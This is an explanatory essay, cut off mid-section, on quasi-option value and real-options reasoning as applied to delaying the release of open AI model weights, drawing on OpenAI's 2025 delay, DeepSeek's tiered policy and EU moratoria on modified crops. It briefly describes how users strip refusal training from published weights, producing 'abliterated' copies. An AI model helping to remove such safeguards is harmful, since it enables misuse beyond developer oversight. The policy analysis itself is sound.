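# Quasi-option value and the decision to wait before releasing AI model weights

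## What is being decided when model weights are released or withheld?

Quasi-option value, a term from environmental economics, is what a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible step when better evidence may arrive in the meantime. Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible because the developer cannot take them back. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later.

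OpenAI had planned to publish a language model for anyone to download in mid-July 2025, its first such release since GPT-2. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would delay the launch to run more safety tests and look again at "high-risk areas". He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that the model couldn't be retired after release (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, twenty-five days after Altman's post (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

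Altman argued that a mistake would be permanent and that a few more weeks might show whether OpenAI was about to make one. He did not claim that anyone had found the model dangerous.

### Weights and where they sit

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns its input into useful output, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Training takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights takes very little of either, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

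A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and modify. This is less than open source in the traditional sense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves, and this matters more for misuse than being able to rebuild it.

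The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers that the developer controls and people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). Every request passes through those servers, which gives the developer powers it would mostly lose by publishing the weights.

| Power under hosted access | What remains after publication |
|---|---|
| Log requests and investigate suspicious ones | The developer sees traffic on its own service only, and nothing of what people do with their own copies |
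| Refuse, by filtering requests and answers | The filters stay behind with the service; refusals trained into the weights travel with them, but users can train them away |
| Patch a fault | The developer can publish a corrected version, while the faulty one stays in circulation |
| Ban a user | The developer can forbid uses in a licence, but cannot cut off a copy |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can take down its own download page; other people's copies keep working |

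A published model may refuse harmful requests on the day it is released, but people can later remove the safety training that makes it refuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of copies of OpenAI's model that have been deliberately altered in this way, known as "abliterated" versions. Licences are little better at preventing misuse. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

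A developer that hosts its model can ban people who misuse it. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* discussed the recent disclosure that people had used Claude, a model hosted by the AI company Anthropic, in ways that could support biological weapons work. Anthropic could ban and report those users because they were using its own service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, Anthropic would probably never have known.

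Hosting a model gives its developer only partial control over how it is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective against misuse but vulnerable to some attacks, and notes that some misuse is hard for monitors to detect, such as a harmful task broken into innocent-looking steps. A hosted release also stays reversible only as long as nobody steals the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers cannot shut down systems that other people build from leaked or published weights. A developer that waits to publish therefore has to guard the weights in the meantime.

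### Three choices, not two

Public argument tends to set "open" against "closed", as if a developer chose once and for ever. A developer with a finished model has a third course, and the tree looks like this:

- **Release now.** The weights are public from today, whatever later evidence shows.
- **Wait and decide later.** The developer hosts the model, gathers evidence for a period, and then chooses again:
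  - if the evidence is reassuring, it releases;
  - if the evidence is bad, it keeps the model hosted or withdraws it;
  - if the evidence is still thin, it can wait another round, at a further cost.
- **Never release.** The developer rules out publication today, whatever later evidence shows.

Of the three options, releasing now, waiting and never releasing, only waiting lets the developer use what it learns in the meantime to decide whether to release the weights. So an argument against permanent refusal, such as that it would deprive researchers of a useful model, does not by itself count against waiting, because a developer that waits may well release the weights in the end, as OpenAI did. An argument for waiting also does not support permanent refusal.

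A pause counts as waiting, rather than refusal, if some evidence would end it, but the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. When OpenAI delayed its model in July 2025, Altman gave no new date, and The Decoder's headline called the delay indefinite. If the delay had lasted three years, people who wanted the model would have been no better off than if OpenAI had refused outright to release it.

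The risk-management profile recommends the middle option. It advises developers to begin with closed or structured access (use under conditions that the developer sets), and to publish weights only when no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time and they are confident enough in how they are managing the risk. OpenAI's pause was narrower because the company spent those weeks on testing and had no public service to monitor. It therefore collected a different kind of evidence from what logs of real use would have provided.

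### Which harms, and compared with what

Two dangers dominate the debate about withholding weights: help with biological weapons, often grouped with chemical weapons, and help with cyberattacks. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, observes that leading developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major attack of either kind as a credible concern. Nearly all the company safety frameworks tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report* also include both dangers.

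In both cases, people fear uplift, the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task that comes from using the model. Cyberattacks happen constantly and leave traces, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsiders his earlier views after a run of critical software vulnerabilities became public that October. He thinks the cyber risks of AI models, open or otherwise, began to materialise that month, but he sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. A biological attack would be far rarer and possibly far worse, so few people would want to rely on actual attacks to learn how large the risk is.

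Both dangers count against a release only to the extent that the release adds harm beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This added harm is called marginal risk. If a model explains how to exploit a well-known software flaw, but a search engine, an older open model and a textbook do too, publishing the model adds almost nothing to the danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and proprietary models, though it adds that most current evaluations still do not do so systematically.

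DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models, bases its release policy on comparisons with existing models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek may release a model that is less capable in the relevant area than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. DeepSeek withholds a model that reaches the global frontier unless the company can document a sufficient safety margin below its own red lines. It also has to test candidates for open release without its hosted service's filters, because people who download the weights will not have those filters.

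Marginal risk is the right idea, but it is easy to misuse. If every developer measures its model against the last one published, each release can look harmless, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases in risk can add up. The existence of an equally capable hosted model is also weaker evidence that a release adds little risk if the host would notice and ban malicious users. The *Frontier Open-Weight* framework uses DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, to show that a comparison on release day is not enough. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around the safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further.

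Nobody has a firm estimate of the risks or benefits of releasing model weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unresolved. Özcan and her co-authors say that open weights give startups, teachers and governments tools they could not otherwise use, and let independent researchers examine a model directly, but they concede that studies of the economic effect are scarce.

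### Weighing outcomes that are uncertain and spread over time

Comparing the branches of the tree takes three pieces of ordinary reasoning.

Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet with a one in four chance of winning £100, and otherwise a loss of £20, has an expected value of £25 minus £15, or £10. When weights are released, the benefits are likely and moderate, while the worst harm is unlikely and very large. Nobody knows the probability of that harm well, and a small change in it can determine whether the expected value is positive or negative.

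Discounting converts future benefits and harms into today's terms. At 5% a year, £105 next year is worth £100 now. Postponing a benefit or a harm therefore makes it count for somewhat less. Over a delay of a few months this adjustment is small, and people usually lose more from not being able to use the model during that time.

Updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence, based on how much more likely that evidence is if what we fear is true than if it is false. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have an infection, and a test catches 8 of those 10 but also flags 9 of the 90 healthy patients. Of the 17 patients who test positive, 8 are ill, so a positive result raises the chance of infection from 10% to about 47%. A negative result lowers it to about 2%, because 2 of the remaining 83 are ill. How much a doctor should revise the probability depends on both error rates, and a test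 that flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate would leave it unchanged.

### When waiting can teach anything

Waiting has a value as a way of using information only if three conditions hold together.

Waiting has quasi-option value only if the developer is uncertain about something that could change its decision. If it would publish the weights whatever the evidence showed, or would never publish them, collecting more evidence has no information value. Such uncertainty does exist for the most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies applied stronger safeguards as a precaution in 2025, some because they could not rule out that further evaluation would show that a new model had crossed a danger threshold.

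The step must be irreversible, or at least very hard to reverse. If OpenAI could have recalled every copy of its model, it could have published in July, watched what happened, and pulled the weights in September if things went badly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the moment when weights become public, because the developer cannot undo anything after that. Some outside control may remain. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but he accepts that the developer has lost control by then. The asymmetry between releasing and withholding matters as much as the permanence. If withholding a model for a year also did damage that no later release could repair, both choices would have irreversible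 effects.

Last, there must be a real prospect of learning something in time to affect the decision. *Beyond the Binary* warns that without tracking or evaluation beforehand, the world may find out that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release and misuse, which is far too late to inform the developer's decision. Some evidence, such as what thousands of strangers can do with a model once they can retrain it, may also come only from releasing the weights. Nor does waiting produce evidence by itself. A developer that hosts its model for a year without reading the logs or running a test will know no more at the end than at the start, and its users will have gone a year without the weights.

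## How is the value of waiting before an irreversible step calculated?

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting by studying a planner who can develop a tract of wild land now or leave it alone for the present. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much the undeveloped land will be worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) began from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated chance outcomes as certain. Cost-benefit analysts did much the same with land, replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average and recommending development if the total was positive.

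Arrow and Fisher showed that this method favours development too much. According to Graham-Tomasi's summary of their result in *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), preservation has an extra value that the averages leave out if the planner may later learn its true benefits. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value (QOV) and subtracted it from the net benefits of development. Claude Henry published a closely related result in the same year. He showed that a planner who works from averages and ignores the chance of learning will take the irreversible step too readily, and he named this the irreversibility effect. Fisher (1997) admitted in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had made this mistake.

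### Why the result needs no fear of risk

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use a two-period model in which a planner chooses now whether to develop or preserve land, and the uncertainty is resolved by the next period. Only a planner who preserved the land can then choose again, picking the better use in each possible future. On average, the result is at least as good as committing to one use today. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

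The calculation does not depend on the planner disliking risk. The planner adds up expected benefits, and the gain from waiting comes from making a better choice later, so a developer that is willing to gamble can still have good reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to the name to avoid confusion with an older "option value", which Burton Weisbrod had introduced in 1964 and which later research traced to risk aversion.

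Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a partly realistic case, the habitat of a wild, perennial relative of maize in Mexico's Sierra de Manantlán. Breeders might use the plant to produce a cheaper crop. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. Even so, the option value was $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop at once only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop for any positive difference.

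Other work connected the value of waiting to the value of information, which is what a decision-maker gains on average from learning something before choosing. Conrad (1979), in *Information, Option, and Existence Value*, traced option value to the expected value of perfect information, and examined the link in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980). Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that option value and the value of information are related but distinct.

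Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value (QOV) is the value of information on the condition that the planner waits. If developing today is the best choice, even allowing for what research might find, the research is worth nothing to the planner because it arrives too late to use. QOV can still be positive in this case, since it measures what the research would have been worth if the planner had waited. A positive QOV is therefore not enough on its own to justify waiting.

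Their argument also assumes that the evidence will arrive whether or not the planner develops the land. That is reasonable for the wild maize, because its worth depends on research into the plant, and clearing the hillside would not make it any clearer. Graham-Tomasi points out that the assumption fails for oil exploration, since finding out how much oil lies under a wilderness takes some development. It also fails for model weights to the extent that only a release would show what strangers can do with them. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need changing if the planner can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none, but publishing a complete set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice.

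### A worked example

Suppose a developer already offers a finished model as a hosted service. The illustrative figures below are in today's money and include only what open release would add to hosting.

- If the developer releases the weights now, it adds benefits of 10 during a waiting period of some months.
- Release adds a further 90 after that period, whether it happens now or at the end of the wait.
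- There is a 10% chance that the open model is dangerous. If it is, release also causes harm of 600, all of it after the waiting period.

The net present value (NPV) of releasing now is 10 + 90 − (0.1 × 600) = 40. The ordinary rule is to go ahead whenever NPV is positive, so an analyst who followed it would release the model today.

Now suppose the developer waits and learns for certain whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance the model is safe, in which case the developer releases it and gains 90. If the model is dangerous, the developer keeps it hosted and gains nothing extra. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, about twice as much as releasing today.

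If the developer learns nothing while waiting, waiting is worth only 30. The developer would still release the model at the end, because 90 − 60 = 30 is better than nothing, but it would have given up 10 by waiting. Real evidence falls between these cases. If monitoring missed some dangers and raised some false alarms, waiting would be worth less than 81, but never less than 30 to a developer that used the monitoring sensibly.

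### Four values and a rule

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses symbols for these amounts. The number in brackets is 1 if the developer releases now and 0 if it does not. The letter is *l* if the developer will learn before choosing again, *p* if it can postpone the choice but will learn nothing, and *n* if the choice is now or never.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
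| V^l(1), V^p(1), V^n(1) | Release now. All three are equal, because no later choice remains | 40 |
| V^l(0) | Wait, learn the truth, then take the better option | 81 |
| V^p(0) | Wait, learn nothing, then take the option that looks better on average | 30 |
| V^n(0) | Do not release now, and never release later | 0 |

Three differences between these values matter for the decision:

- NPV = V^n(1) − V^n(0) = 40 − 0 = 40
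- QOV = V^l(0) − V^p(0) = 81 − 30 = 51
- SOV = V^p(0) − V^n(0) = 30 − 0 = 30

Quasi-option value is the extra value that a developer who waits gains from learning whether a release would be dangerous. In this example, a dangerous release would bring 90 in benefits and 600 in harm, a net loss of 510. Learning whether the release is dangerous lets the developer avoid a 10% chance of that loss, so the quasi-option value is 51.

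The simple option value (SOV) is the value the developer keeps by being able to release later, even if it learns nothing. Without this term, holding the model back today would appear to lose the full 40. Traeger points out that a decision-maker who turns a project down today can still carry it out later, and so gives up only the value lost to the delay.

His rule is to act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

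In the example, 40 is less than 51 + 30 = 81, so the developer should wait. The rule works because it compares two advantages over never releasing. QOV and SOV add up to V^l(0) − V^n(0), the full advantage of an informed wait, and NPV is the advantage of releasing now.

Subtracting SOV from both sides gives a more practical version. NPV − SOV is 40 − 30 = 10, which is the delay cost, the benefit the developer loses during the waiting period. Waiting is therefore better exactly when QOV exceeds the delay cost. Here QOV is 51, so the developer should wait unless early release would bring more than 51 during the waiting period alone. Fisher and Hanemann's threshold for the wild maize has the same form, comparing $0.328 billion with the current advantage of development.

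This shortcut assumes that a developer would release at the end of the wait if it learned nothing, as this one would. If the developer would keep the model hosted instead, SOV is zero and the developer has to compare QOV with the whole NPV.

Discounting alone can make a project worth less if it is delayed. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. Waiting delays the whole project by one period, which multiplies its value by a discount factor β, which is below 1. The SOV is then β, the QOV is β/2, and waiting is better if β is above two-thirds. If β is 0.95, delay reduces the project's value by 0.05 and learning adds 0.475.

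### How the answer changes with the chance of harm

The 10% chance of danger is the least certain figure in the example. The table below varies it and keeps everything else the same, including the assumption that the developer learns whether the danger is real by the end of the wait.

| Chance that release is dangerous | NPV of releasing now | Value of waiting and learning | QOV | Best choice today |
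|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 0 | Release |
| 1% | 94 | 89.1 | 5.1 | Release |
| 2% | 88 | 88.2 | 10.2 | Wait, by a hair |
| 10% | 40 | 81 | 51 | Wait |
| 15% | 10 | 76.5 | 76.5 | Wait |
| 20% | −20 | 72 | 72 | Wait |
| 50% | −200 | 45 | 45 | Wait |
| 100% | −500 | 0 | 0 | Never release |

At a 1% chance of danger, waiting would avoid an expected loss of 5.1 but give up 10 in benefits, so the developer should release the model. The break-even chance of danger is just under 2% (10 divided by 510).

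At a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, the NPV of releasing it immediately is negative. A developer that believed it had to make a final decision now would refuse to release. It would then lose the option to wait, which is worth 72 because there is an 80% chance that the model is safe and would bring 90. The possibility of learning more is therefore a reason against permanent refusal at 20%, as it is against immediate release at 10%.

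QOV rises until the chance of danger reaches 15% and then falls. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) explains this pattern in terms of financial options. In the example, QOV is the smaller of two amounts, the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model (510 × the chance of danger) and the expected gain from releasing a safe one (90 × the chance of safety). Below 15%, an uninformed developer would release, so learning is useful because it can prevent the release of a dangerous model. Above 15%, an uninformed developer would refuse, so learning is useful because it can allow the release of a safe one. QOV peaks at 15% because an uninformed developer would have no reason to prefer either choice.

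QOV is zero in the top and bottom rows because there is nothing left to find out. It can also be zero when a great deal is uncertain. Suppose the harm from a dangerous release were 60 instead of 600. The developer would then release the model at the end of the wait even if it knew the model was dangerous, because 90 − 60 still leaves 30. It would also release a safe model, so no finding would change its choice. QOV is therefore zero, and waiting only loses 10. Graham-Tomasi proves a general version of this for natural resources, showing that the prospect of better information justifies more caution only if different findings could lead to different decisions.

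Likewise, if a developer has already decided to release the weights at the end of the wait, waiting is worth 30 rather than 81, no matter how good its monitoring is.

### The Dixit–Pindyck value

Economists who study business investment have their own measure of the value of waiting, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compare an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up the option and can no longer wait for better information before deciding.

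The Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV) is the most that a decision-maker can get from being able to act now or later, less the most it can get if it must act now or never:

DPOV = max{V^l(1), V^l(0)} − max{V^n(1), V^n(0)}.

In the example, this is the larger of 40 and 81, minus the larger of 40 and 0, which is 41. The quasi-option value was 51.

Fisher argued in his 1997 paper (published in a journal in 2000) that the two measures are equivalent. He reasoned that postponing is valuable only because the investor learns something, and that learning is valuable only because the investor can postpone. Both points are fair, but his algebra contains an error. He subtracted the best result without learning from the best result with learning and cancelled the terms that appeared in both, which is valid only if waiting is the best choice in both cases. In the example, a developer that expects to learn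 should wait and gets 81, whereas one that expects to learn nothing should release now and gets 40. Fisher's cancellation would in effect replace that 40 with 30, the value of waiting without learning.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, identified the flaws in Fisher's proof. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into QOV and a "postponement value" unrelated to information. In Traeger's symbols, the postponement value is V^p(0) − V^n(1), or SOV − NPV. In the example it is 30 − 40 = −10, the delay cost with its sign reversed. Adding this to the QOV of 51 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 41. This is the net gain from waiting, while QOV is the gain from learning before subtracting the delay cost. After Mensink and Requate (2005) published their argument in the same journal, Fisher conceded that the two values are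 equal only in special cases.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, defended part of Fisher's claim. They noted that Mensink and Requate had considered only projects that an uninformed investor would start immediately. The two values are equal if the uninformed investor would wait and would gain nothing by investing later without new information. This is the case in the 20% row of the table, where an uninformed developer would never release. The developer therefore loses nothing by waiting, and both values are 72.

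The Dixit–Pindyck value is the simpler guide to action. If it is positive, the developer should wait, and if it is zero, the developer can fall back on NPV. QOV can mislead anyone who compares it directly with NPV. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* illustrates this with Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now, and from the next period on it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, the NPV of building now is 600 and QOV is 227. The investor should wait, because waiting is worth 545 without learning the later price and about 773 with it, which is more than the 600 from building now. An investor who only compared 600 with 227 might build at once.

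The paper concludes that QOV has limited use in practice and recommends the Dixit–Pindyck value instead. Its example shows that QOV alone cannot settle a decision, but the investor can decide by comparing QOV with the delay cost, which is only 55. Traeger thinks that QOV and SOV together are more useful for showing what the trade-off consists of. It makes sense to keep the two parts separate for model weights, because different facts affect them. If early release became twice as useful, the delay cost would rise from 10 to 20 and the Dixit–Pindyck value would fall to 31, while QOV stayed at 51. Worse monitoring would lower QOV without changing the delay cost. Both changes lower the Dixit–Pindyck value, so a fall in that value alone would not show which had happened.

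Authors use the term "quasi-option value" (QOV) for different quantities. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or of preserving for ever, whichever is greater. In the running example, that definition gives 41, which Traeger calls the Dixit–Pindyck value.

### Counting the same gain twice

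Counting a QOV of 51 as a benefit of caution, alongside the harm that caution avoids, counts the same gain twice. The value of 81 for an informed wait already includes the 30 that the developer would get without learning and the 51 that it gets from learning.

Adding QOV to the value of waiting is a mistake that can reverse a decision. Suppose early release would bring 60 during the waiting period instead of 10, perhaps because defenders urgently need the model. The NPV of releasing now is then 60 + 90 − 60 = 90. An informed wait is still worth 81, so the developer should release now. An analyst who added QOV would value waiting at 132 and recommend delay, even though it is worth 9 less than releasing now.

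The OECD manual warns against treating QOV as one more component of an asset's value. It quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors, who describe QOV as "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". They say that measuring it requires comparing a strategy that uses later evidence with one that does not. Anyone who can already work out the best strategy does not need to calculate QOV, because the result would only confirm that strategy.

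QOV is a legitimate correction to a calculation that left out learning, which is how Arrow and Fisher used it. Suppose a developer ignores what it might learn by waiting, values releasing now at 40 and waiting at 30, and so prefers to release. If a regulator charged it 51 for immediate release, the value of releasing would fall to −11, and waiting would be better by 41. That gap is correct, even though the developer never considered learning. The charge would be wrong for a developer that had already included learning in its plans. For the same reason, anyone adding a premium for irreversibility to an estimate should first check whether the estimate assumes one choice or a series of choices.

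### How large measured values are

The logic of QOV is well established, but few studies have measured its size. Graham-Tomasi observed in 1993 that hardly anyone had tried to estimate it in real cases, and the OECD manual still describes the evidence as limited. The manual also suggests that a better question than the size of QOV is whether the possibility of waiting and learning would change the decision. A small QOV may be enough to change it when the alternatives are close in value, as in the 2% row of the table.

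In one of the few studies the manual cites, Erwin Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that uncertainty about the value of tropical forest in Costa Rica justified conserving more of it than if its value had been known. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to the rest of the world and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer. The manual notes that a 1996 study suggested the same, but that there is too little evidence to tell whether the finding is general.

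Surveys have produced larger figures. Jay Corrigan and colleagues asked people about improving the water at Clear Lake in Iowa, either immediately or after a year in which they could learn more about what the improvement was worth to them. The cost of committing early came to more than 75% of what people were willing to pay on average. The survey covered only 158 people, who answered a hypothetical question about their own enjoyment of a lake. In a survey in Sardinia, people who had been told that scientists might learn more about a coastal wetland were willing to pay more to avoid irreversible changes. These answers suggest that people will pay to keep their options open, but they are little help in estimating how much an expert body would gain from waiting for evidence about a rare disaster.

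The Costa Rican result is probably the more useful warning for decisions about model weights. In the running example, raising the chance of danger from 10% to 20% lowers NPV by 60, which is more than the original QOV. The developer should wait in both cases, but only because the example assumes that the developer will learn for certain whether the weights are dangerous. With weaker evidence, the margin would be smaller and the choice would depend much more on the estimates of benefit and harm.

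## What did the same method show for genetically modified crops?

Most of the results so far assume that the harm from a dangerous release is 600. European governments had no such figure when they decided on genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Pollen can carry genes from a modified plant to its wild relatives, and banning the crop later does not remove those genes from the wild plants. Some EU member states blocked new approvals until the European Commission proposed further legislation, which led to a de facto moratorium from 1998.

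*Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2002) examines whether the moratorium was right for one crop, a sugar beet that survives weedkillers that kill ordinary beet. It uses real-options analysis, the approach of Dixit and Pindyck's book.

### A hurdle for benefits that keep changing

Profits from a crop remain uncertain because prices, yields and costs change every year, whereas in the running example a single finding resolves the uncertainty at the end of the wait. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel worked out when to invest under such conditions and found that the value of waiting could be significant. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains a version in which a project costs a fixed amount *I* and is worth *V* today. *V* follows a geometric Brownian motion, so it moves in tiny random steps,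 each a percentage of its current level, around a steady trend.

The right to invest is then worth *A* × *V*^β, where *A* is a constant. If *V* rises by 1%, this right gains about β% in value. Two conditions determine *V*\*, the project value at which the investor should stop waiting:

- The right to invest must be worth exactly what the investor gets by using it, *V*\* − *I*.
- The right must be gaining value one for one with the project. Otherwise the investor would do better to act slightly sooner or later.

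The right gains β × (*V*\* − *I*)/*V*\* for each unit that the project gains. Setting this equal to 1 and rearranging gives

V\* = [β/(β − 1)] × I.

The multiplier β/(β − 1) is called the hurdle rate. It is always above 1, so benefits that merely cover the cost are not enough. β itself comes from three inputs:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

- *r* is the riskless interest rate. A higher rate makes it cheaper, in today's money, to pay the cost later, and so raises the hurdle.
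- δ is the payout rate, the share of the project's value that the investor gives up each year by waiting. A higher payout rate lowers the hurdle.
- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. Higher volatility raises the hurdle, because an investor who waits can still take advantage of a rise in value and can avoid the loss after a fall.

Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 5%. The terms in *r* − δ vanish, leaving β = ½ + √(¼ + 0.1/σ²). With volatility of 20%, σ² is 0.04, β is about 2.158 and the hurdle is 2.158/1.158, or about 1.86. With volatility of 40%, σ² is 0.16, β falls to about 1.435 and the hurdle rises to about 3.3. A project that costs 100 must be worth about 186 at 20% volatility, or about 330 at 40%, before the investor should commit. If the payout rate were 10% and volatility 20%, the hurdle would be about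 1.32.

### Solving for the harm

Demont and his co-authors applied the rule to crops by separating effects that stop when farmers stop planting from effects that continue. The reversible net benefits, *W*, are mostly cheaper weed control and better yields, minus the higher price of the seed. The irreversible costs, *I*, include the spread of genes, loss of biodiversity and weeds that become resistant to the herbicide. The irreversible benefits, *R*, arise because the new beet needs less of the older pesticides, some of which do lasting damage to wildlife and farmers' health.

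Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, use a hypothetical farmer to show why *R* matters. To switch to the new beet, he must buy a €1,600 machine that he cannot resell. The beet will bring in either €300 or €100 a year forever, with equal chances, and he will know which after a year. At 10% interest, investing now is worth €400 and waiting a year is worth €636, so he should wait. If he also receives a one-off grant of €500 for planting, which he keeps whatever happens, investing now is worth €900 and waiting is worth €864. Each euro of irreversible benefit offsets a euro of irreversible cost, and here the grant is large enough that he should invest now.

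The same chapter extends the idea of an irreversible cost to damage that later reverses naturally. Insects that have become resistant to a crop's built-in toxin may lose that resistance once farmers stop planting the crop, but the farmers do not recover what they lost in the meantime.

The rule for releasing a crop is therefore

W > [β/(β − 1)] × (I − R).

Nobody could supply a figure for *I*. One database listed more than 3,300 publications on the safety of modified organisms from the 1990s, yet most of the studies of gene transfer from beet suggested that field trials could not predict what would happen on ordinary farms. Demont and his co-authors therefore turned the rule round and solved it for the harm:

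I\* = R + W ÷ [β/(β − 1)].

Later papers named *I*\* the maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible cost, or MISTIC. It is the largest lasting harm the crop could cause and still be worth releasing immediately. People who cannot estimate the harm may still be able to judge whether it is above or below this amount.

### One euro per household

Demont and his co-authors took *W* from an economic model of the EU sugar market, and *R* from published estimates of the damage from pesticides and carbon dioxide. Since no European farmer had yet adopted the beet, they assumed that growers would adopt it half as fast as American farmers had adopted herbicide-tolerant soybeans, until it covered 75% of the beet area. They estimated trend and volatility from beet growers' gross margins (revenue minus variable costs) between 1973 and 1995. They used a riskless interest rate of 4.5% and a required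 return of 10.5% for an investment of this risk.

| | Reversible benefit, *W* (€ per hectare a year) | Irreversible benefit, *R* | Hurdle | Tolerable irreversible harm, *I*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 179 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 145 |
| Germany | 179 | 1.57 | 1.36 | 134 |
| Finland | 251 | 0.74 | 3.69 | 69 |
| EU | 199 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 121 |

Finnish growers stood to gain more per hectare than French ones, but Finland's past margins led to a much higher hurdle, so its tolerable harm was less than half of France's. For the EU as a whole, tolerable harm was €121 per hectare, or €103 million a year, which is roughly one euro per household. The moratorium cost about €169 million a year in lost reversible benefits.

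Demont and his co-authors concluded that the moratorium was right if the average household valued the possible lasting harm at one euro a year or more. *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet*, the journal version, repeats this condition. In 2002 they doubted that households would accept the loss of biodiversity for less, given how reluctant Europeans were about modified crops. In the later chapter, they used the same figures to question whether the moratorium was right. The tolerable harm was 76 times the crop's irreversible benefits, which also concerned biodiversity, the environment and the climate, and they found it hard to believe that the harm could be so much larger than the benefits.

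Neither comparison measures the harm. People may pay to avoid modified food because they dislike eating it, and labels could deal with that without a ban. The factor of 76 is informative only if spreading a gene and spraying less pesticide have effects of similar size, and nobody knew whether they did. Dividing the threshold by the number of households also makes it sound small, although the total is €103 million.

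A deeper limitation is that Demont and his co-authors derived the hurdle by treating the irreversible costs as certain and letting only the growers' benefits vary. The EU's figure of 1.67 therefore reflects two decades of beet margins and no evidence about ecology. In their model, a government that waits learns whether the beet will be profitable, but not whether it will be harmful, which is what supporters of the moratorium wanted to learn.

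### What nine years of waiting changed

Bt maize carries a gene from a soil bacterium for a protein that kills the European corn borer, whose larvae tunnel through the stalk. Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006), in *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve*, calculated the tolerable harm from Bt maize as of 1995 and again as of 2004 for the five EU countries where the borer matters most. The need for more information had been one of the main arguments for delay, so comparing the two results gives some idea of what the delay achieved.

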